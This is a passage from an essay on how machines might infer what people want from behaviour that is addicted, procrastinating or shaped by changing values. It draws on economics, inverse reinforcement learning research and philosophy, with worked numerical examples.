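Here A is how much each extra unit of S adds to the value of smoking a little more, and B is how quickly the harm from each further unit of S grows. A higher σ makes the condition easier to meet, so people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

Someone could regret smoking and still be following her best plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that a day is worth 10 to a woman if she has never smoked. Once she smokes heavily, a day with cigarettes is worth 6 and a day without them is worth 2. She would be better off if she had never started, but going without today would make the day worth 4 less. If the effects of past smoking vanished after 30 days without cigarettes, quitting would make each day worth 4 less for a month and 4 more from then on. She would carry on smoking only if she valued things a month away at less than half their value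 today.

Becker and Murphy compare a smoker who says she wants to stop but can't to a single person who wants to marry but can't. In their view, each will make the change once she finds a way to raise its long-term benefits far enough above its short-term losses. A smoker who tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging is looking for such a way, and Becker and Murphy expect many of these attempts to fail. They grant that addicts are often miserable, since divorce or the loss of a job may have led to the addiction, but hold that addicts would be "even more unhappy if they were prevented from consuming the addictive goods". A machine that acted on this account would look for a less painful way for her to quit and wouldn't take away her cigarettes in the meantime.

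Some evidence suggests that smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, together with the information that followed, had cut cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent after 11 years. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier statistical support for their theory was very fragile, but its own new test shows that smoking fell after American states passed cigarette tax increases and before those increases took effect.

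This counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future. It is weaker evidence that their smoking matches their preferences, because a smoker who expects to give in to her cravings also has a reason to cut down before cigarettes become more expensive.

### Smoking as a mistake

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the opposite premise, that addicts' use is often a mistake. Experience makes a person sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and she understands this weakness and tries to manage it. According to *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of the paper, addictive substances disturb how the brain forecasts near-term pleasure. A cue can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she smokes regardless of her preferences. In this model, her utility function is the one that guides her when she is not in that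 mode.

But *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes addicts' use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue. An observer therefore has to sort the smoker's nine cigarettes into rational choices and mistakes. If he discards the mistakes and applies the noisily rational formula to the rest, the result depends almost entirely on how he sorted them.

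| Cigarettes he counts as mistakes | Choices left | Inferred preference, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 smoked, 1 refused | Smoking, by 2.2 |
| Six | 3 smoked, 1 refused | Smoking, by 1.1 |
| Eight | 1 smoked, 1 refused | Neither |
| All nine | 1 refused | Not smoking, by an infinite amount |

Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience to help with the sorting, so the observer would need evidence beyond the person's choices. They draw partly on a distinction that the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson make between *wanting* a drug and *liking* it. Wanting is the pull that a drug or its cues exert on a person, and liking is the pleasure she gets from it. In Berridge and Robinson's theory, repeated use can strengthen the pull without increasing the pleasure. A smoker could then crave her twentieth cigarette of the day far more than she enjoys it.

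If an observer could measure both wanting and liking in the smoker's brain, he would have something like an independent estimate of c, but he would still need a reason to treat wanting without liking as an error. A runner may feel driven to finish a marathon she has hated since the tenth mile, and few people would conclude that she doesn't really want to finish. In the smoker's case, wanting without liking looks like a mistake largely because she says it is one.

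### Addicts who behave alike

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an account of why it matters that a smoker says she wants to quit. People have desires about their own desires, which he called *second-order desires*. A person may also want a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which he called a *second-order volition*.

Frankfurt imagined addicts with the same physical condition who always give in to the drug. The *unwilling* addict hates his addiction and fights it without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The *wanton* addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. The *willing* addict is glad to have the desire for the drug. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, if a desire to abstain ever took over, he would do whatever was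 necessary to get the craving back.

Inverse reinforcement learning would assign the willing and the unwilling addict the same reward function if it had only a record of their drug use. Someone who wanted to help them would get the unwilling addict into treatment and leave the willing one alone. The agency measure uses more information, because a policy also covers what each addict would do if the craving faded. But the willing addict's efforts to restore his craving would raise the score of "getting the drug" only if they worked.

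A second-order desire can also mislead an observer. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. A machine that treated this as a preference for the drug would harm him. Someone can also fight a habit without objecting to the desire behind it, as when a smoker wants to quit but doesn't particularly mind still wanting to smoke. A utility function can record these differences if its outcomes include which desires a person has as well as what she does, but few researchers who infer rewards from behaviour describe outcomes in that much detail.

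### Paying to be stopped

The two addicts would respond differently to some offers, so an experimenter could try making such an offer. For example, a smoker who prefers to go on smoking has no obvious reason to hand over money that she will lose if she smokes.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered randomly chosen smokers in the Philippines a savings account tied to quitting. Those who accepted paid money into the account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

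About 11 percent of those offered the account opened one. Smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers in the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 / 0.11). But according to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, 66 percent of those who opened an account failed to quit. Other smokers were offered cards meant to help them manage cravings. Almost all of them accepted, but the cards had no effect on quitting.

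Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board. The urine tests make the quitting figures hard to dismiss on that ground, but it is less clear what they imply about smokers' preferences.

Becker and Murphy's smoker follows a consistent plan, so a penalty for departing from it is of no use to her. If she wants to quit, she can do so without risking her money. The demand for accounts therefore seems to count against their theory. But deposit collectors also visited some clients frequently, and J-PAL notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from these visits. A rational smoker might open an account for the encouragement. The lasting effect at 12 months fits their theory as well as any other, because six months without cigarettes would have reduced her stock of past smoking.

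Even if she wants the penalty itself, her demand for it doesn't show why. Giné and colleagues list three kinds of theory that predict this demand: that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, that each person contains two selves, and that temptation is unpleasant. These theories describe her utility function differently. If she has two selves, one of them may want the cigarette. In some models of temptation, she has a single consistent utility function and dislikes having to resist a cigarette within reach.

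A larger experiment on phones shows how researchers use offers of this kind to estimate error. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 study of about 2,000 American adults and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers temporarily paid some of them to use these apps less, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. The payments still had an effect after they ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming, as in Becker and Murphy's model. The limits were optional but substantially reduced use, which suggests that people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

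Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model in which addiction combines habit with self-control problems. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, so someone may have a craving she would like to be rid of and still set no limit on her use.

The same method could supply the smoker's missing number, c. Suppose that each morning, before any craving, someone offers to lock away her evening cigarette, and she accepts three times in four. With β still at 1, the noisily rational formula implies that she prefers not smoking by ln 3, or about 1.1. If craving plays no part in the morning, and the cigarette is worth the same to her at both times, then 2.2 − c = −1.1 and c is 3.3. The calculation uses only her choices as data, but it assumes that her morning choices show what she wants and her evening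 choices show what she wants plus a disturbance.

### Contracts that point both ways

This method also works only if people accept such offers because they want to be stopped. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this in a gym experiment with 1,248 people. They offered contracts that penalised people for missing a target and paid nothing for meeting it. Many people accepted contracts to go more often, and these contracts increased their exercise. But about half of these people also accepted a contract to go less often.

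It is hard to think of a want that would explain signing both contracts. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people signed partly because they misjudged what the contracts were worth to them and held mistaken beliefs. Measures of how inconsistent people were over time had little connection with whether they signed, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of such inconsistency. They estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

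If signing is partly noise, then the 11 percent of smokers who opened accounts may include some who had no particular wish to quit. Their later success would not show that they had wanted to quit when they signed, since even a smoker who signed by accident would have reason to stop to get her money back. In the morning calculation, if the smoker accepts the lock partly from confusion, we can no longer infer a preference of 1.1 from three acceptances in four, so c is unknown again.

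The fall in demand needn't mean that people who learned about their inconsistency stopped wanting to exercise. A woman who learns that she will probably miss her target anyway has a good reason to refuse a contract that fines her for missing it. In *When Commitment Fails*, for example, 55 percent of low-income savers who chose their own savings plans and penalties defaulted and lost money, perhaps because the penalties were too weak to keep them to the plan. So neither refusing a contract nor breaking one is good evidence that a smoker is content to smoke.

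Even given Carrera and colleagues' results, an experimenter could test the smoker more carefully by offering her one contract that fines her for smoking and another that fines her for not smoking, and repeating both offers on different days. If she keeps signing the first and refusing the second, confusion about contracts is an unlikely explanation for her choices. Some people would pass such a test, since about half of those who signed up for more gym visits in Carrera and colleagues' study turned down the contract for fewer.

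It would show that she consistently wants, when calm, to be stopped later. Treating the calm choice as the correct one requires a further assumption, which is not always right. A woman whose parents taught her that pleasure is sinful might agree every morning to give up her evening glass of wine, yet enjoy it every evening with nothing wrong in her brain. Her choices have the same pattern as the smoker's, but her morning choice may be the one that needs correcting.

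## A procrastinator who plans to start tomorrow

The smoker and the wine drinker each want one thing in the morning and another in the evening, but people can show the same pattern without a drug or a craving. A physiotherapist gives a man with a bad back exercises that hurt a little on the day he does them and leave him almost free of pain the day after. Every evening he decides to start tomorrow, and the next day he puts it off again.

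Philosophers use the Greek word *akrasia*, often translated as weakness of will, for acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Economists usually model it as *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now.

### Why tomorrow looks better

Suppose the exercises lower his utility by 6 on the day he does them and raise it by 10 the day after, and he gives half weight to any gain or loss that comes later than today.

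| When he considers one day's exercises | Discomfort | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| The day itself | −6 | 5 | −1 |
| The day after | Already past | 10 | 10 |

From a day away the exercises are worth doing, so he plans them. On the day they aren't, so he puts them off. In general, a present-biased person values a stream of daily utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

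u₀ + b × (γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …),

where γ is the ordinary discount factor and b is the extra cut that everything after today takes. In the example γ is 1 and b is one half. The formula began as a model of how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and the economist David Laibson applied it in 1997 to a single person's successive days.

Psychologists often use a smoother curve, *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. With k at 1, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

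The only kind of discounting that never produces such a switch multiplies value by the same γ for every day of delay, so that b is 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from two main conditions: preferences depend on how far away a reward is, not on the calendar date, and people prefer to get otherwise equal rewards sooner. In reinforcement learning, γ also keeps totals finite over an endless future, so engineers often set it for convenience. An engineer who does this while inferring what a person wants also assumes something about how that person weighs the future.

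### What consistent discounting implies about him

A definition that assumes consistent discounting has to explain why he never exercises. If he finds the exercises as unpleasant as he says, skipping them is right for him only if

10γ < 6,

which means that he discounts by more than 40 percent a day. At that rate a reward a week away keeps less than 3 percent of its value, and he would hardly bother to book a summer holiday in January. If he does book one, the remaining explanation is that he values a day without back pain at less than 6. A machine that accepted this would cancel the physiotherapist.

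Kosoy's agency measure has a similar problem because it evaluates a whole policy from a single starting point. A utility function that gives the procrastinator's back its full value scores badly, as the smoker's health function did, because the very short policy "exercise every day" achieves more utility under it than his own policy does. Including the halving in the utility function doesn't help either. From the first day, the best policy is then to skip the exercises once and do them every day after that, but he never does them.

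An observer could instead drop the assumption of consistency, but would then have to say how the person deals with their own inconsistency. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising one step later costs 16, and its benefits, worth 30, arrive a step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, which divides a value t steps away by 1 + t, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined and it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

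- A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan. He joins and exercises.
- A *naive* person expects to keep to the plan and doesn't. He joins and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees that he would go home, so he never joins.

All three have the same reward function, but someone who watched the third man walk past the gym might easily conclude that he doesn't care about exercise.

Knowing exactly how a person discounts still isn't enough. Let c be the discomfort of the back exercises and p the benefit. Suppose an observer knows that the man halves everything after today, and works out from how often he skips that exercising is worth −1 to him on the day. That gives

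−c + p/2 = −1.

A discomfort of 6 and a benefit of 10 fit this equation, but so do a discomfort of 1 and no benefit. Without the halving, the exercises are worth 4 in the first case and −1 in the second. The observer therefore can't tell whether the man would exercise if he were more patient. Asking him to sign up the day before would distinguish the two cases, but only if he neither likes nor dislikes signing up for its own sake.

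Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, some other reward function fits the same behaviour but recommends a different policy, unless the observer plans with the same first-step discount as the person he is watching. More data doesn't remove this ambiguity. The result matters for a machine meant to correct someone's impatience, because the machine has to plan with a different discount from that person's.

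Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices face the same ambiguity, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note in a survey of both fields. Some have tried to detect present bias by looking at who finishes a task just before its deadline. But a perfectly consistent person may also leave his tax return to the last week, because each day he hopes for a quieter one tomorrow. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that if the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, the pattern fits any b and any γ, given a suitable spread of costs and benefits from day to day. (The proof covers people who foresee their future bias perfectly and people who don't foresee it at all.)

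They also calculate the error made by an analyst who knows the long-run discount factor and the average and variance of the payoffs, but guesses the wrong shape for their distribution. If a person's true b is 1, this analyst would estimate it at anywhere from 0.56 to 0.82 and wrongly conclude that the person has a substantial bias.

It can help if the analyst also sees what the person would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. In Heidhues and Strack's example, 20 days of these data give a close estimate of b, but 5 days give almost no information about it. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study cases where some known factor changes a person's future payoffs but not present ones. They find that the data then usually determine the discount factors in principle, but that precise estimates are hard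 to get because changes in the known factor provide little information about the reversals that define present bias.

### Inferring the bias together with the preference

People seem to handle this problem every day. If a friend says she is going out for a salad and comes back with a doughnut, we don't usually conclude that she wanted a doughnut all along. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that makes the same kind of inference. It models many possible people who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own inconsistency and how often they slip at random. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them would probably have acted as the observed person did.

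In the examples, people walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The program infers that she is either very erratic or naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

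Evans and colleagues then gave the program three lunches in which one person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54 percent, plus or minus 7 points, thought the person preferred the café. That is close to the program's figure but also compatible with an even split.

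Their other experiments give clearer support. When 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. People who had not seen that evidence more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary tastes, and the program ranked the explanations in much the same way.

These experiments show that the program's inferences from behaviour roughly match people's, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need another standard to judge it by. The program also defines a preference as the utility left after removing the discounting. It can therefore report that Alice wanted the café and gave in to the doughnut, or that she preferred doughnuts all along, but not that she wanted the café at noon and the doughnut at ten past without either want being a mistake.

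A program could also infer failings other than impatience in this way. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number depends on the situation. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their model predicted people's actions correctly 65 percent of the time on the road and 72 percent on the motorway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The reward function it inferred was consistent with the standard method's, so in these tasks a better account of how people plan improved the predictions without much changing the account of what they wanted.

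### Platforms that count minutes

Social media and video companies infer what users want on a far larger scale, mostly from how long people stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, when the guest who emptied it may have hoped the host would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side that reacts to each item and a thoughtful side that looks ahead. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. The impulsive side takes the next item with probability p, whether or not the thoughtful side has had enough. Each item the thoughtful side wants is worth v to it, and every item takes up time worth W. On average,

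session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value to the thoughtful side = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those he watched because he couldn't stop. If the value would be negative, he stays away. With q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, he wants five items per visit, and the results are as follows.

| Chance that an item hooks him (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to his thoughtful side |
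|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because he stays away | 0 | 0 |

A company that keeps adjusting its content to lengthen sessions ends up in the fourth row, where the user gets nothing out of his visits. If it makes one more such adjustment, he deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are quitting a site are often its heaviest users.

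The company could also have reached ten items per session by offering things he wanted more of. With q at 0.9 and p at 0, sessions are just as long and worth 10 to him. Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had meant to stay, and checking whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. But the company shouldn't aim to cut unwanted items to zero, because some content is both harder to put down and more worth watching.

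They explicitly assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the user's actual ones. Without that assumption, the fourth row would describe a user with one satisfied side and one dissatisfied side.

### Whether he has changed his mind

The present-bias formula doesn't quite describe akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement. On the day itself, the man with the bad back values the exercises at −1, so he skips them because he then prefers to. If that is the whole story, he never acts against his judgement, because his judgement changes every morning and reverts by the evening.

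The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people really do act against a judgement they still hold. In a 1970 essay he explained why this is puzzling. If someone judges one action better than another, it seems that he must want to do it more, and that he will do it if he is free to. Davidson's answer was that a person can judge that all his reasons taken together favour exercising without drawing the further conclusion that exercising is simply the better thing to do. He later argued that explaining such failures requires thinking of the mind as having partly independent parts, so that a desire in one part can interfere with another without being a reason for the change it causes.

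Richard Holton, another philosopher, separates akrasia from weakness of will. In his view, a weak-willed person gives up a resolution too easily, and temptation often works by changing what he thinks is best. The man on the sofa may sincerely believe that one day makes no difference, but he is still weak-willed, because the purpose of his resolution was to get him past such thoughts. If he skips the exercises because he has a fever, he has revised his resolution for a good reason and isn't weak-willed.

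A definition would need to look for different things under Davidson's account and Holton's. If the man on the sofa still thinks he ought to be exercising, a definition could use that judgement without choosing between his earlier and present views. If he has changed his mind, it has to choose between two judgements that were each sincere when he made them. Asking him on the sofa would give some evidence of which is the case. Both probably happen, perhaps to the same man in the same week. Holton's account also requires someone to decide what counts as giving up too easily, and a record of the man's behaviour doesn't settle that.

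### The planner and the doer

If the procrastinator has changed his mind, a definition that returns a single utility function must either favour one *time slice* (the person as he is at one moment) or combine several. Favouring him as he is when he plans in the evening, or as he is when he has to start the next day, would be a normative assumption.

Most of the other slices agree with the planner. Of the three views in the first table, only the one from the day itself is against the exercises, and even on that day he favours exercising on every other day. It is also hard to see why pain should matter less because it comes tomorrow. The man would probably say this if a friend asked him over dinner, and he might sign a commitment contract like the smokers' to make sure he exercised.

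On the other hand, the man makes his plan before he has to do the exercises. He counts the discomfort at 3 then, and at 6 when he has to go through it. People also plan with less information than they have on the day, when they know how they slept and what else has come up. And some plans are better dropped. A father who resolves every week to work through Saturday, but always takes his children swimming instead, has the same pattern of choices as the man with the bad back. Many people would hope that a machine serving him would favor the swimming over the plan to work.

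One could decline to favor either choice. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for conflicting choices ranks neither exercising nor skipping above the other if "the day before" and "the day itself" count as two frames. This is safe, but it gives a machine no reason to remind him about his back.

The procrastinator's planner seems to be right, mainly because tomorrow's self, who gets the benefit, agrees with him. In the father's case, his children and his own memories of those Saturdays count against the planner. So the answer seems to depend on what is at stake in each case, and a rule that always favoured the earlier or the calmer slice would get some cases wrong.

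### Bargaining among selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose *Breakdown of Will* (2001) did much to spread the idea of hyperbolic discounting, describes the will as a bargain among successive selves and doesn't treat either slice as the real person. Each self would like the others to do the exercises while he takes the day off, and none can force the rest. But each can see what earlier selves did, and takes it as evidence of what later selves will do.

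On its own, exercising today is worth −1. But if the man believes that he will exercise tomorrow only if he exercises today, the total is −1 + 2 = 1. If today's choice settles a whole week, the total is −1 + 6 × 2 = 11. Ainslie calls policies that tie later choices to the present one *personal rules*. A rule lasts as long as the person regards each choice as a precedent, so it can break if he believes that an exception, such as skipping exercise on his birthday, won't count. Ainslie also thinks that rules can become too strong, as with a miser who can no longer spend money on anything.

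Two men with identical preferences on every day may therefore behave in opposite ways, because one trusts himself to keep the rule and the other, who broke it last month, does not. Under a definition that assumed consistency, only the first man would count as valuing his back.

Kosoy has made the related suggestion that when a person's preferences shift over time, the slices may turn out to behave as one agent without any change to her framework, through what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*. Agents who know that they reason alike can expect to reach the same conclusion, so each should choose whatever would be best if all of them chose it. The man's slices are about as alike as separate agents can be. If each reasoned this way, he would exercise every day and an observer could infer a sensible utility function from his behaviour, but he doesn't exercise.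 Kosoy offers superrationality only as a possibility and says that she may have to extend the framework.

Christiano had earlier asked Kosoy about a similar case: what her approach would return for a committee, where the right answer is presumably some bargain among the members. Kosoy replied that if the members have settled on an *efficient* policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another, then some weighted sum of their utility functions explains what the committee does. A machine that maximised this sum would also produce an efficient result. She noted that the members might have struck a different bargain if they had had the machine's wider options, and she wasn't sure how serious a flaw that was.

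Christiano objected that almost no real committee has reached an efficient policy, and that assuming otherwise avoids the hard part. The man with the bad back, who never exercises, hasn't reached one either. If he exercised every day for a week, the first day's self would gain 11. Each later self would lose 1 by exercising but gain 10 from a day with little pain, so even the last day's self would gain 9 overall. Because every self would be better off, no weighted sum of their utilities could make never exercising the best policy, and the weights that Kosoy's answer relies on don't exist for him.

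She answered Christiano that a good definition would give most weight to what people do after thinking for a long time. In her example, someone usually takes a homeopathic pill when he has no time to think, but takes conventional medicine once he has worked out what the evidence implies. The inferred utility function assigns higher utility to whichever pill works. Christiano would rather directly predict the outcome of a long process of reflection and use that.

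Either approach suits a person whose mistake could be corrected by thinking. The man with the bad back, however, already understands the exercises and has all evening to think about them. If he thought more, he might adopt a rule like Ainslie's, or he might find a better excuse for putting them off.

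## A person deciding whether to become a parent

Having a child can permanently change what a person values, whereas the man with the bad back changes his mind every morning and changes it back by evening. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes wondering for more than ten years whether to adopt. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike given his current values. But he has watched friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with friends. If his values changed in the same way, he might be content as a parent, and he might also be content if he stayed childless. A machine built to help him would have to use his current values, the values he would have as a parent, or some mixture of the two.

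### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul made parenthood the main example in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without it, and also changes her core preferences. Both features cause trouble for anyone who wants to decide by expected utility. The argument from missing knowledge, which Paul also makes in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), goes roughly as follows:

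1. To choose by expected utility, a woman needs a number for each outcome.
2. The number for having a child depends largely on what it would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. So she has no number to use.

Paul illustrates the third step with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary may know all the physics of colour, but she can't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her until she sees it.

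Paul holds only that choosing to have a child, or to stay childless, isn't rational if the woman bases the choice on what she thinks having a child would be like for her. She could still decide rationally on other grounds, such as a moral duty.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that Mary can estimate the value of a new experience even though she can't know what it is like. They imagine a fairground closet that offers a rare experience. Thousands of people have gone in, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has excellent reason to go in, although she has no idea what will happen to her. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to avoid it.

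Reports from parents are more mixed, but she can treat them as probabilities. In an invented example of Pettigrew's, 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. If a woman has no reason to think she is unusual, its expected utility for her is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If childlessness is worth 0 to her, she should narrowly prefer it.

However, she may be unusual without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on the work of the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't just assume her own chance is one half. Moss concludes that such a woman lacks the knowledge a rational decision requires. Pettigrew thinks this sets the standard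 too high, since people often have to act on well-supported estimates that fall short of knowledge.

Paul also objects that someone who decides by survey is no longer deciding for herself. Pettigrew replies that such a person consults the survey as evidence about what *she* would value, which is different from copying the majority's moral opinions. His reply seems right, provided she doesn't ignore what she already knows about herself.

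Paul suggests that a person can choose whether to discover what parenthood is like, and value the discovery whether the experience is pleasant or not. This makes sense for tasting durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't stand. Pettigrew objects that novelty is only one of the things that make an outcome good or bad, and that deciding by novelty alone is no better than deciding by beauty alone. Raising a child also takes about twenty years, and most of that time comes after the parent has discovered what parenthood is like.

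The woman doesn't know how much utility being a parent would have for her. This is less of a problem for a definition of what she wants than it is for her, because that utility may exist anyway, and a definition that receives complete information could use it. The more serious difficulty is that the utility would reflect the preferences she would have as a parent, which would differ from the ones she has now.

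### Changed values without a new experience

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he thinks he may lose his ideals as he grows older. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

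The young nobleman presumably knows what life on an estate is like, so Paul's argument about missing knowledge doesn't apply to him. His problem is that he and his older self may understand all the same facts and still want different things done with the land. The procrastinator's later self is at least grateful for the exercises, but the older nobleman may resent the document for the rest of his life.

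The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit concluded in "Big Decisions" (2006) that the usual standards of rational choice don't apply to choices of this kind, which can't easily be undone and which change the beliefs and desires a person would use to justify them. According to Pettigrew, she also came close to proposing that people should consult their higher-order preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. A man who now prefers childlessness but wishes he wanted children would then have a reason to adopt. But another man may be glad that he prefers childlessness and, if he became a father, be just as glad that he preferred fatherhood. His higher-order preferences would support different choices before and after he became a father.

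In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who knows that he would prefer to be single if he married and would prefer to be married if he stayed single. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to what is prudent for him. The single man's envy of married people is therefore no reason to marry. He should compare how he would feel about being married if he married with how he would feel about being single if he stayed single.

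### A weighted sum over selves

Pettigrew also judges each life by the selves who are part of it, but they include the one who is making the decision. He treats a person as a group of selves and gives each outcome a weighted average of their utilities. For the probabilities, he simply uses the present self's beliefs, since they should already take account of whatever she knows about her other selves. Suppose a woman's utilities are as follows:

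| Outcome | Her present self | Her later self, living that life |
|---|---|---|
| Childlessness | 10 | 9 |
| Parenthood | 4 | 12 |

If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, then

childlessness = 10w + 9(1 − w) = 9 + w,

parenthood = 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w.

Parenthood scores higher than childlessness only if w is below 1/3. At w = 1/2, for example, childlessness scores 9.5 and parenthood scores 8. The calculation can include uncertainty about who she will become. If there is a one-in-four chance that she will be a parent who values parenthood at 0, its average value to her later self falls from 12 to 9, and parenthood then scores lower than childlessness unless her present self has no weight.

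Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that could determine the weight w. One possible rule gives every remaining year of the person's life the same weight. If she expects to live another fifty years, her present self would then have a weight of about 0.02, so her present objections to a change of values would hardly ever affect the decision. Pettigrew argues that nothing requires equal weights, because they could leave her alienated from her own decisions.

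He prefers an approach inspired by Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is how closely two selves are connected, for example by shared memories and beliefs. A later self would get more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one, including by shared values. But the woman might then have to use different weights for the two lives, because her later self would share fewer of her present values as a parent and so get less weight. If her present self has a weight of 1/4 in both lives, parenthood scores 10 and the life without a child scores 9.25. If her present self has a weight of 1/2 in the life with a child, parenthood scores only 8, so the life without a child scores higher.

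Giving less weight to a future self who has changed a lot suits the nobleman, who would disown his older self anyway. It is harder to accept for a woman who would be glad of her child for fifty years, because her gladness would count for less if having the child had changed her a lot.

Past values raise a similar problem. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew argues that past values may sometimes deserve weight, and gives the example of a woman who wanted for years to be a musician and has recently turned to physics. If a woman had always longed for children but stopped wanting them last month, it seems at least permissible for her to give that longing some weight.

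Paul's more general objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the method treats a person's future selves like third parties, even though the woman is deciding who she herself will become.

### Whether the selves share a scale

The sum also requires the parent's 12 and the present self's 10 to be on the same scale. But each self's scale and zero point are arbitrary, as the traveller's were. If the parent's zero point were two units higher, her 12 would become a 10, and parenthood would have the higher sum only if w were below 1/7.

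When several people choose a restaurant together, shifting one person's zero point doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every restaurant's total. But the parent the woman might become exists in only one of her two possible futures, so shifting the parent's zero point changes the total for parenthood and not the total for childlessness.

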